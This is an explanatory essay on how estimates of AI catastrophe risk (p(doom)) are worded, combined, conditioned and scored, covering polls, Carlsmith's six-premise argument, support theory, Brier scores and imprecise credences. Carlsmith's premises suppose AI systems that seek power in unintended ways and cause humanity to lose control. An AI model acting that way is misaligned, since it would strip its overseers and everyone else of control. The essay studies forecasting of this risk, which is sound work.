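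A listener can reasonably treat a second forecast as strengthening the first. Suppose the listener and two advisers all start at 50%, and each adviser moves to 68% after seeing separate evidence. Each adviser's evidence slightly more than doubles the odds, so together they justify odds of about 4.5 to 1, or 82%. The effect can be large for rare events. If everyone starts at 1% and two people with separate evidence each arrive at 10%, the combined evidence justifies 55%.

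But AI researchers don't have separate evidence. They read the same papers and talk to one another, so a second estimate of 10% adds little to the first. Mislavsky and Gaertig tested whether the effect changed when listeners thought the advisers had the same information, and found no strong evidence that it did.

Repeated warnings that AI catastrophe is "possible" would probably make it seem somewhat more likely, even if each speaker only meant that nobody can rule it out. Repeated statements that it is "unlikely" would probably make it seem less likely, which could also mislead people. For example, if two experts call extinction "unlikely" and mean a 10% chance, a listener who had never taken the idea seriously has good reason to become more concerned, but the word might make her less concerned.

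These predictions go far beyond the evidence. The experiments used two forecasts about a share price in one sitting, not hundreds of posts about everyone's death over several years, and Teigen and colleagues measured perceived likelihood, not worry. The forecasts also came from two different speakers, whereas a person who ruminates repeats the same warning to herself. The repetition might affect her as a series of advisers would, or the warning might lose its effect, but the experiments didn't test this.

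### An optimist at 15%

When asked about her p(doom), Lina Khan called herself an optimist and then put the risk at about 15%. The word and the number seem to clash. A 15% chance is a little less than the chance of rolling a six with one die. It is five times the median estimate of the experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and about forty times that of the superforecasters.

"Optimist", like "hope", describes the speaker's attitude more than the odds, so it isn't a verbal probability and doesn't have to conflict with an estimate of 15%. Teigen cites research in which people's typical hopes had anywhere from a 20% to a 90% chance of coming true. "Optimist" also depends on a comparison, since someone who says 15% is an optimist compared with people who say 50% but an alarmist compared with the superforecasters.

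Khan was stating her own estimate, so her answer is closer to the engineer's situation than any of the medical trials are. The word "optimist" draws attention to the 85% chance of avoiding extinction rather than the 15% chance she gave. A listener who heard only the word would probably guess a much lower risk, and one who heard only the number might assume that Khan was frightened. Hearing both is more informative, because it shows that she thinks the risk is substantial but doesn't regard the outcome as settled. It's unclear whether calling herself an optimist made the 15% easier for her to live with.

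### "Somewhat likely" in a poll

In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely various predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". One was "AI will destroy humanity". Twenty percent called it very likely and 34% somewhat likely (53% combined, due to rounding). Another 32% called it not very likely and 14% not likely at all.

Respondents made their own judgments but had to express them in the poll's words. The poll gave no deadline and had no "not sure" option or anything like "unlikely, but a real possibility". A respondent who thought the risk was 10% had to choose between "somewhat likely", which emphasizes that the catastrophe could happen, and "not very likely", which emphasizes that it might not. If she wanted to express concern, she might well have picked "somewhat likely".

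The average p(doom) behind the poll depends almost entirely on how one translates the answers. Both sets of numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Answer | Share of respondents | If people use "likely" loosely | If people use "likely" strictly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Somewhat likely | 34% | 15% | 60% |
| Not very likely | 32% | 3% | 20% |
| Not likely at all | 14% | 0% | 1% |
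| Average p(doom) | | 16% | 45% |

Other answers in the poll suggest the looser reading, that "likely" meant something could well happen. Sixty-one percent said it was likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% said it was likely to become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it, so at least 24% said both. Those two answers are rather hard to reconcile if "likely" meant more probable than not. The looser reading is also closer to the results of surveys that asked for percentages, in which the median was 2% among college graduates and 11% in the AI Impacts poll, although those surveys had different samples and questions.

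So a worried person who takes the 53% to mean that most Americans expect AI to destroy humanity is reading too much into it. The figure doesn't measure fear either. In a separate YouGov survey that asked about concern instead of likelihood, 41% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race, and 45% were not. Only 14% were very concerned. Among those who said they were or weren't concerned, 48% were concerned, slightly fewer than the 53% who called destruction by AI likely, even though the concern question covered every technology.

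## Conditional estimates and the sense of control

Someone who thinks AI is dangerous only if companies race to build it has no good answer to the YouGov question. She has to guess how likely a race is, combine that with how dangerous it would be, and pick "somewhat likely" or "not very likely". Conditional estimates let her state the two parts separately. They might also be less distressing than a single number, because "30% if there is a race" suggests that people could do something about the risk.

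### Adding up the cases

The engineer split her 10% according to how hard AI turns out to be to control. Suppose a colleague of hers prefers to split the future by how AI development goes, and settles on three cases:

| What happens by 2050 | How likely he thinks it is | Risk of catastrophe in that case | Contribution to his total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress stalls | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Advanced AI arrives with strong safety work | 40% | 5% | 2% |
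| Advanced AI arrives in a race | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Total | 100% | | 11% |

The engineer's 10% came from the same rule, the law of total probability. When exactly one of several cases must happen, it adds up the risk in each case, weighted by how likely that case is:

P(doom) = P(stall) × P(doom given stall) + P(safety) × P(doom given safety) + P(race) × P(doom given race)

The rule fails if the cases overlap or leave out a possibility. A race in which companies also do strong safety work would fit two of his rows, so he has to decide in advance which row it belongs in.

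His estimate is 11% whether or not he writes out the cases. But the table shows that most of the 11% comes from the race case, and that moving one percentage point of probability from the race case to the safety case would lower his total by a quarter of a percentage point.

Quoting a single row can mislead, because "30%" is nearly three times the colleague's p(doom) and "5%" is less than half of it. News outlets added conditions to Hubinger's figure that he had never set, and dropping a condition is at least as easy. Even leaving out the possibility of a stall changes the figure. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, distinguish p(doom) from p(doom|TAI), the risk of extinction once there is transformative AI, which they define as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. If the colleague assumes that progress doesn't stall, his figure rises from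 11% to about 16% (11% divided by 70%). He could truthfully give either number at a party, and his listeners probably wouldn't know which one they had heard.

### 70% at Harvard, 5% among researchers

Surveys can differ in the same way. The 70% median from the Harvard event, for example, depends on the assumption that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk there in March 2026 and then answered questions from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at the university. The two men told the audience to make this assumption in the survey reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The median rose from the 40–60% bracket before the event to the 60–80% bracket after it, and 70% is the midpoint of the second bracket.

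Kestin and Soares took most of their wording from a 2023 survey question that did not tell AI researchers to assume that nobody would intervene. The median answer from 1,321 researchers was 5%. The survey also had two other versions of the question, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One set a limit of 100 years, and the other covered only catastrophes caused by humans failing to control advanced AI. Neither version included the assumption.

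The colleague could give the two surveys very different answers without changing his mind. He would answer 11% to the researchers' question, and 30% to the Harvard question if he took "unimpeded" to mean a race.

But the assumption is unlikely to explain most of the gap. The audience had chosen to come, and its median was already around 50% before Soares spoke. Its members also picked one of seven brackets, whereas the researchers typed a number. And AI improved a great deal in the two years between the surveys. Kestin and Soares mention all these problems and add that people may feel pressure to report a high risk right after hearing someone argue for one.

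Nobody asked the audience how likely they thought unimpeded development was, so their p(doom) can't be calculated from their answers. For example, someone who puts the risk at 70% if development is unimpeded and 10% if it isn't, and thinks the two cases are equally likely, has a p(doom) of 40%. Kestin and Soares didn't ask about worry either, but they found that people became more confident in their estimates, especially those who had known little about the subject.

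### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made one of the best-known conditional estimates of AI risk. Carlsmith gave an argument with six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

| By 2070: | Probability |
|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how power works | 65% |
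| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building versions that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building versions that will, but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

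Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note has no new figures for the individual premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had revised. Raising both 40% figures to 57% would have doubled the total.

Carlsmith's chain of premises covers only one route to catastrophe. AI could also take power if one of the premises is false, for example if someone builds a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He therefore treats the product of the probabilities as a lower bound, and said he would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

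He acknowledged that the number was unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on, among other things, his mood. Breaking a p(doom) into parts does not necessarily protect it from the estimator's mood.

### More steps, lower total

Some critics think that a long chain of premises produces a total that is too low. If a conclusion depends on ten premises, each 99% certain given the ones before, it is about 90% likely. But someone who is reluctant to go above 90% for any premise will estimate about 35%.

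People may also fail to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. By the fifth premise, AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage in a world that had strong reasons to prevent it. Humans in that world are evidently bad at controlling AI, so they are more likely to lose control completely than people today might guess.

In 2023 a group of superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's premises. Their overall estimate was 1%, but the product of their median answers to the six premises is about 0.2%, so the choice of method can change an answer fivefold. The gap isn't clear evidence of bias, because a group's median answers to each premise don't have to multiply to its median overall estimate.

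Carlsmith replies that some events happen only if many things go wrong, and that people can miss this when they estimate the probability directly. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again came to about 5%. This is only weak reassurance, because he was already used to the six premises and was trying to keep his numbers consistent.

### More routes, higher total

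Listing several routes to the same disaster tends to have the opposite effect. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a level of support, s, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. People judge the probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A as:

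s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Suppose "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 1 for the engineer and "AI doesn't cause a catastrophe" has a support of 9. She will say the chance of a catastrophe is 10%. Spelling out the catastrophe as "an AI takeover, an engineered plague or some other disaster" may remind her of possibilities she had overlooked, or make them more prominent. If this doubles the support for a catastrophe, her estimate will rise to 18%. If spelling out the ways for things to go well doubles the support for the alternative instead, her estimate will fall from 10% to 5%.

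*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) found this pattern when doctors made their own estimates about imaginary patients. The researchers described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 experienced physicians and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes. On average, the physicians gave 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but the averages add up to 164%.

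The problem didn't arise when there were only two possibilities. Medical students estimated either the chance that the same man would survive his stay in hospital or the chance that he would die there, and the averages were 78% and 21%, which total 99%. So someone who estimates only the chance of catastrophe, or only the chance of avoiding it, may escape a bias that could affect someone who adds up separate estimates for takeover, misuse and accident.

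Requiring the probabilities to add up to 100% doesn't solve the problem. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 59 other doctors the case of a young woman with abdominal pain and told them she had only one condition. When the list named two diagnoses plus "none of the above", the doctors gave "none of the above" a probability of 50%. When the list named three more diagnoses, they gave those three and "none of the above" a combined probability of 69%, and the probability of gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

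The colleague's table has the same weakness. If he divided "race" into a race between companies and a race between countries, its total share might grow from 30% to 45%, while the stall shrank to 20% and the safety case to 35%. His p(doom) would then rise from 11% to about 15%, although he had learned nothing new. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail, which for him would mean describing the good outcomes as fully as the bad ones.

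Extra detail can also make an event seem less likely. Students in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) read short stories, such as one about a cheerful girl who loves stuffed animals. Some judged how likely she was to hate "some types of pets", and others how likely she was to hate "horses or some other types of pets". Across all the stories, naming an unlikely example like horses lowered the average estimate from 56% to 45%, while naming a likely one, such as tarantulas, made little difference. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found the same pattern in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*. Redden and Frederick (2011) found in the six studies of *Unpacking Unpacking* that detail often lowered estimates because people took a complex description as a sign that the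 event was unlikely.

A list of AI disasters that begins with a far-fetched one could therefore lower someone's p(doom), while a list of plausible ones they had forgotten could raise it. The best protection is probably to make a direct estimate as well and, if the two differ, to find out why.

### Asking about policies instead

Soares's co-author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has warned about AI for decades but dislikes p(doom). *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces his five objections. He wants the probability of doom to depend on what people do. He points out that people who give the same number may have very different ideas of how AI works. He thinks forcing a rough intuition into a number "may do violence to your own mind", and that most people lack the training to give a meaningful one. He also complains that the number has become a sort of astrological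 sign, which doesn't help anyone think calmly about the facts.

Conditional credences answer the first objection and, if the conditions are informative, much of the second. They strengthen the third and fourth, because the colleague now needs six figures instead of one.

Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. One reader of the post asked whether he meant a treaty, a US regulation or a decision by the leading laboratories. Another pointed out that every policy leaves some risk, so people need to know whether "prevent" means reducing the risk to 10%, 1% or zero. The answer also doesn't show how worried someone is, since two people with p(doom)s of 2% and 60% could support the same treaty.

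People who can't agree on a p(doom) might still agree on a safety law. In a similar case described by a commenter, two people argued fruitlessly about free speech but reached agreement once they discussed what rules they wanted on social media.

The post's author suggested keeping two numbers, one for the risk if people build superintelligence soon with present techniques and one for the risk all things considered. One reader objected that others would quote the first as if it were the second. This is the same mistake as quoting one row of the colleague's table, and people could make it even with both numbers clearly labeled.

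A worried person might not find the policy question comforting. One commenter's answer was a permanent worldwide halt to building human-level AI, enforced by a treaty between the United States and China. The commenter added that no policy may be enough if such AI turns out to be cheap to build.

### Does "if" give people control?

A sense of control can reduce fear, even when the control isn't real. In 1989 the psychologists William Sanderson, Ronald Rapee and David Barlow had 20 patients with panic disorder breathe air containing extra carbon dioxide, which can set off panic attacks. They told every patient that whenever a light was on, turning a dial would reduce the gas, but the dial did nothing. The light stayed on for ten patients and off for the other ten. Two of the patients who thought they had control had a panic attack, compared with eight of those who thought they had none.

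This is a large effect, but the experiment was small and the situation was very unlike a p(doom). The patients were breathing the gas at that moment and believed they could reduce it themselves, whereas the conditions in the colleague's table are mostly up to governments and AI companies. The patients were also calmer because they believed something untrue. If the conditional form calmed the colleague by convincing him that he could personally stop a race, it also made his beliefs less accurate.

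His actual influence is tiny, though not worthless. Suppose that years of campaigning would move one millionth of the total probability from the race case to the safety case. His p(doom) would fall by a quarter of a millionth, too little to make him feel safer. Across eight billion people, however, that reduction would save about 2,000 lives in expectation. That may be a good reason to campaign, and some people find worry easier to bear when they are also doing something useful. But it could also make him feel guilty about taking time off.

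Conditional estimates may be worse for people who dwell on the worst case. Like a range, "30% if there is a race" includes a number higher than the speaker's overall estimate, and it gives these people a story to picture. News about AI can then seem to confirm the story. Some updating is reasonable. If the news convinces the colleague that the chance of a race is 50% rather than 30%, and he reduces the other two cases in proportion, his overall estimate should rise to about 16%. On a bad day, he may skip the calculation and treat the race as certain.

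People who feel they control none of the conditions may read the table as a list of decisions that strangers will make for them. No one controls the engineer's condition, and she might find that discouraging or be relieved that it isn't her job to fix it.

No published study seems to have tested whether conditional estimates of a catastrophe worry people less than a single number does. In a simple experiment, researchers could show some people "11%" and others the three cases with the same total, then measure perceived likelihood, worry and sense of control separately. They would also need to vary whether participants could influence the conditions, because any benefit might otherwise come from having more information. Participants would still be reacting to a researcher's estimate rather than their own. To learn about p(doom), researchers would have to find people who already have one, ask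 some of them to rewrite it as conditionals, and check on them for several weeks.

For now, anyone who gives a conditional estimate should include the total risk in the same sentence, as they should with a range. For example, they could say "about 11%, mostly because there might be a race".

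## What each form costs in accuracy

A form that calms someone may also make her estimate of the risk less accurate. Testing this requires a way to grade forecasts, and forecasters usually use two criteria.

The first is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. But calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

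The second is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 and which also rewards telling the wet days from the dry ones. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% gets 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. (Some tournaments add up the squared errors for both outcomes, which just doubles every score.)

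Suppose an event has a probability of p and someone reports q. Her expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Multiplying this out gives p − 2pq + q², which is the same as:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Even a forecaster who knows p exactly will get the first part of the penalty on average. The second part is zero only when q equals p, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, meaning that people do best on average by stating their true credence. A penalty equal to the plain difference instead of the squared one would not be proper, because someone who believed 10% would expect a penalty of 0.18 for saying 10% and only 0.10 for saying zero.

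A person whose credence is 10% might instead say "2% to 30%". The table shows how accurate she or a listener can expect to be after replacing that range with a single number, assuming the true probability is 10%.

| Number reported | Where it comes from | Expected score | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Her credence | 0.0900 | |
| 7.7% | Geometric midpoint, √(2% × 30%) | 0.0905 | 0.6% |
| 16% | Arithmetic midpoint, (2% + 30%) / 2 | 0.0936 | 4% |
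| 2% | Lower end | 0.0964 | 7% |
| 30% | Upper end | 0.1300 | 44% |

The geometric midpoint does well here only because it happens to be near 10%. If the true probability were 16%, the arithmetic midpoint would be exactly right. Nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe, so a worried person can use the formula only to calculate how much accuracy she should expect to lose by misstating her own estimate.

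Most of these losses in accuracy are small and take many events to detect. To show that 16% is a worse forecast than 10%, with the difference at about two standard errors, a researcher would need around 400 independent events that each had a 10% chance. Showing that 7.7% is worse than 10% would take about 2,800. A p(doom) concerns one event, and if that event is extinction, forecasts can be scored only if it doesn't happen. In that case, 10% scores 0.01, 2% scores 0.0004 and 0% gets a perfect score, whatever the risk really was.

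The choice of scoring rule matters most for very small probabilities. In one survey, the median answer fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million after a change of question. If the true probability were 2%, the lower answer would raise the expected Brier score by only 2%. Under the logarithmic rule, another proper scoring rule, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. The same error would then make the expected penalty three and a half times as large. A government deciding whether AI risk deserves any of its budget would probably find the logarithmic rule more relevant.

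### Why a range has no score of its own

Scoring a range such as "2% to 30%" with the Brier formula requires a rule for turning it into one number, and the choice of rule is partly arbitrary. The geometric midpoint, for example, depends on which outcome the speaker mentions. For a 2% to 30% chance of catastrophe, it is 7.7%. If the speaker instead gives the equivalent 70% to 98% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the midpoint is about 83%, which leaves 17% for catastrophe. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 8.6% either way. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes using a version of this method to combine different people's forecasts, but not to interpret one person's range.

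It is also hard to tell when a range is wrong. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, ask what a 20% to 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. One answer is that it should rain on 20 to 30 of every 100 days with that forecast. A forecaster who says "0% to 100%" will pass this test in any climate. If an event can happen only once, even a range of 20% to 30% is compatible with it happening or not happening.

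Any penalty for wide ranges is an imperfect remedy. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a person's honest report is the only one that gives her the best expected score. The statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous rule that scores each forecast with a single number can be strictly proper for ranges.

For a single event, a scoring rule can't give people a reason to state a range without also rewarding some people who believe an exact number for pretending to have a range. For example, a rule might give "2% to 30%" a penalty of 0.01 if there is no catastrophe, the same as a plain "10%". If there is a catastrophe, "10%" gets a penalty of 0.81. If the range gets the same penalty, the rule is treating it as 10%. If it gets a larger one, the range never scores better than 10% and sometimes scores worse, so nobody has a reason to state it.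 If it gets a smaller one, someone who believes exactly 10% will do better by pretending to have a range. Changing the 0.01 to another penalty creates the same problem for a different single number.

*Scoring imprecise credences*, by Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, extends the result by showing that any rule meeting some modest conditions scores a range as though it were one number inside it. If that number is the midpoint, a person who says "50%" after flipping a coin a thousand times gets the same score as one who says "0% to 100%" because she has no idea.

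One way to score a range is to give it an interval of scores. If no catastrophe happened, "2% to 30%" would score between 0.0004 and 0.09. A forecast of 10% would score 0.01, which is inside that interval, so the scores wouldn't show which forecast was better. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) argues that whoever will use the forecast has to help decide how to score it. A cautious user might treat "2% to 30%" as 30%, and another might use the midpoint. People with a p(doom) are often their own users, so they can decide which number they would act on, but then they could state that number instead of a range.

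### The case for imprecise credences

The philosopher James Joyce argues that a credence, or degree of belief, often shouldn't be a single number, even though single numbers are convenient to score. As Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler present his argument, a credence should be no more definite than the evidence for it, and evidence is often indefinite. Someone who sees three red balls go into an urn of ten, but doesn't see the colors of the other seven, knows that the chance of drawing red is at least 30% but has no evidence favoring 40% over 80%. Joyce concludes that her credence should be the whole set of probabilities from 30% to 100%, because picking one would claim knowledge she lacks.

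Most of the ranges people give for AI are not imprecise credences in this sense. The engineer has weights for the two scenarios behind her "5% to 30%", so her credence is a precise 10%. Joyce's argument would apply if the weights were arbitrary. If she could say only that control has a 60% to 95% chance of being fairly easy, her overall credence would run from about 6% to 15%, which is much narrower than the range she gave.

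### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that a perfectly rational person always has precise credences. His argument uses two bets on the same claim, offered one right after the other. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5.

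Elga's first premise is that a rational person who cares only about money, and knows that both bets are coming, won't turn both down. The second is that anyone with a precise credence will accept at least one. She will want the first bet if her credence in the claim is below 60% and the second if it is above 40%, and every number meets at least one of these conditions.

The third premise is that people with imprecise credences have no good way to meet this requirement. If someone's credence is "10% to 90%", the first bet looks bad at 90% and the second looks bad at 10%. If she may refuse any bet that looks bad somewhere in her range, she may refuse both and give up a free $5. She could adopt a stricter rule, such as always acting on the midpoint, but then having a range no longer seems to affect her choices.

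The midpoint rule can also produce probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI takeover at 0% to 20%, the risk of catastrophic misuse at 0% to 20%, and the risk of one or the other at no more than 20% in total. The midpoints are 10% for takeover, 10% for misuse and 90% for neither, which add up to 110%. Elga originally wrote that the midpoint rule makes people bet as if they had precise credences. He later accepted a counterexample to this from the philosopher Sarah Moss and said the rule was even worse than he had thought.

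Critics mostly attack the first and third premises. One reply is that a rational person treats the two bets as a single plan, and can see from the start that taking both beats refusing both at every probability in her range. Elga answers that once she has refused the first bet, only the second remains, and given her range, she may refuse that too. But it isn't obvious why she should ignore her earlier choice when people who follow plans do better than people who start afresh at every step. Chandler argues in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga hasn't shown that his principle favors precise credences alone. He also proposes a slightly weaker principle, which at least one theory of imprecise credences satisfies.

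The dispute remains open, but people whose estimate of AI risk is a wide range can fall into something like Elga's trap. Someone who puts the risk at 10% to 90% might put nothing into her pension because the risk could be 90%, and also refuse to take a long holiday because it could be 10% and she ought to be saving, so she ends up with neither. If she had used any single number, or made a plan in advance and kept to it, she would probably have had one of them.

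### How far new evidence should move the estimate

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler think ranges are worth having, but not because they are more accurate. They compare a scholar who knows that President Chester Arthur had mutton-chop whiskers with a man who assumes that every 19th-century president had them. Both are right about Arthur, but the scholar has better evidence, which will matter when they are asked about other presidents.

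A range such as "5% to 30%" can also show a listener that the engineer's estimate could change, which a plain "10%" does not. Suppose new research reports a result that is three times as likely if AI is hard to control as if it is easy to control. The engineer should then raise her probability that AI is hard to control from 20% to 43%, which raises her p(doom) from 10% to about 16%.

A listener who hears "5% to 30%" without weights for the probabilities in that range can't calculate a single probability from it, but can still update the range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes the standard method, which is to update every probability in the range separately. If evidence is three times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when it isn't, 5% becomes 14% and 30% becomes 56%, so the range moves up and gets wider. A range of "0% to 100%" can't be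 wrong, but no amount of ordinary evidence can narrow it, because the updated probabilities still fill the whole range.

She can convey the useful part of a range more directly by saying what would change her estimate: "about 10%, but I'd go to 16% if the next attempts to control these systems failed." Unlike a range, this commits her to something other people can check.

### Rounding a forecaster's numbers

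The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested whether rounding forecasts makes them less accurate. They used forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team of volunteers who competed in tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency. The volunteers gave their own estimates on questions about events such as elections, wars and currency crises. According to Mellers and colleagues, Friedman's group sorted more than 750,000 forecasts from over 1,700 people into categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category and recalculated the Brier scores.

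The researchers were particularly interested in seven categories because US intelligence analysts use a seven-step scale, from "remote" to "almost certainly". Its steps are unequal, so the researchers also tried seven equal ones. The table shows how much rounding raised the mean Brier score.

| Forecasters | Seven unequal categories | Seven equal categories |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 0.5% |
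| Trained teams | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 10.4% |

Grouping untrained people's estimates into categories barely reduced their accuracy, so most of the extra precision was noise. Superforecasters lost much more accuracy. The unequal categories raised their median error score by only 1.7%, however, which suggests that a minority of them accounted for most of the loss. In an earlier test, even rounding superforecasters' estimates to the nearest ten percentage points made them significantly less accurate.

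Forecasters' overall accuracy best predicted whether making finer distinctions improved their forecasts. Training in probability, more experience of the tournaments and frequent updating were also associated with useful precision, but education, numeracy and cognitive ability didn't predict it. Mellers and colleagues take this to mean that people can learn precision. The pattern may also partly reflect keen forecasters both practicing more and choosing their numbers more carefully.

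The seven-step scale would barely change the engineer's 10%. It falls in the category for 5% to 20%, whose midpoint is 12.5%, and if her own estimate is right, using the midpoint would worsen her expected score by 0.7%. The scale would distort smaller probabilities more. Its lowest category covers 1% to 5%, so the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for AI-caused extinction and the experts' 3% would both be reported as 3%, hiding one of the main disagreements about AI risk.

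Superforecasters learned to make fine distinctions by answering hundreds of questions and finding out, often within months, how they had done. Nobody has had that kind of practice with human extinction. Superforecasters' skill may not fully extend even to ordinary questions about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated that progress more than AI experts had.

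### What gets lost between speaker and listener

Rounding affects what the forecaster writes down, but a forecast in words can also be misunderstood by the listener. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30% chance of success, and told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote their report later said they had expected people to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy apparently took it as something better.

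If the engineer says "rather unlikely" and her listener takes it to mean 27%, the average translation in one British and Irish sample, the listener's expected Brier score rises by a third, from 0.09 to about 0.119. This is a much larger loss than rounding caused. The engineer still believes 10%, so her own accuracy doesn't suffer unless she later forgets the number and has to work it out from the word.

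An official scale doesn't help much if people have to look it up. Wintle and colleagues gave 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what probabilities the writers had in mind. Agreement with the official scale averaged 32% with the words alone and 66% when the official range followed the word in brackets. Neither a link to the scale nor a box that appeared when readers moved the mouse over the word improved agreement substantially. In an earlier study of climate reports, readers opened the link only one time in eight. Of the four phrases Wintle and colleagues tested, people agreed least about "unlikely", the word that would describe most p(doom) estimates.

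David Mandel and Daniel Irwin tested in 2021 whether a word adds anything once the number is there. Their 1,202 participants, from Canada and the United States, read a fictional intelligence forecast about whether half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or die. All of them first saw a scale of probability words used by NATO. Some then read that the outcome was "unlikely", some that it had a 10% to 40% chance, and some read both. For other participants, the word was "likely" and the range was 60% to 90%. Numbers alone did better than words alone on all three measures of agreement, and adding the word to the numbers brought no further improvement. Mandel and Irwin also cite a study of cancer treatment in which adding a word such as "common" to a number made people overestimate the risk far more than the number alone did.

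So the engineer can drop "unlikely" from "about 10%, so unlikely" without being harder to understand, though she might still want the word for emphasis. Both experiments measured how well people understood an analyst's estimate of something that could happen to strangers, not how a phrase affects the person who chose it.

### How much precision p(doom) supports

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and regularly asks guests for their p(doom), thinks the answer gives him perhaps one bit of information, which is whether the person is in the broad middle or very confident one way or the other. He considers that bit the most important one. If nearly everyone put the risk between 10% and 90%, he grants, it would be a waste of time to argue about whether 30% or 70% was better, but more than a third of his guests don't accept that range. He cites a debate between the physicist Max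 Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball, whose positions on regulation became much clearer to him once Tegmark had said more than 90% and Ball less than 0.1%.

The one-bit figure is arithmetically about right, since the answer carries 0.92 bits on average if exactly a third of guests fall outside the middle. But that answer doesn't separate very low estimates from very high ones, so it would put Tegmark and Ball in the same category. A useful scale therefore needs at least three steps, for "very low", "middle" and "very high". It probably needs a few more at the bottom, where 5% and 0.1% have very different implications. The engineer's estimate of 10% is also exactly on Shapira's boundary, so a very small change could move it across.

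Well-informed people disagree widely about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a Forecasting Research Institute project with worried and skeptical participants. One group's estimate of the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe was more than 150 times the other's. This gap is another reason to think we learn very little about AI from whether an individual chooses 10% or 12%.

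Most people, then, can't sensibly state a p(doom) more precisely than "about 10%" or "a few percent." This is a judgment, because a rounding test like Friedman's needs outcomes to score forecasts against, and p(doom) has none.

### Forecasting smaller disasters

Forecasts of smaller disasters can be checked against what happens. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a public dashboard on which AI models forecast disasters of many sizes. (Harford calls it the Automatic AI Risks Outlook.) Every week, each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short rationale (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

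The first forecasts came from four leading models, and the dashboard reports their median. The table compares them with human experts' answers to a similar question a few months earlier. The figures are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | AI models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
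| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

This isn't quite p(doom), since humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its members, and AI could take permanent control without killing anyone. The decimals also imply too much precision, since the four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Harford, writing within weeks of the launch, gave the 2050 figure as less than 5%, perhaps because the dashboard had updated in the meantime.

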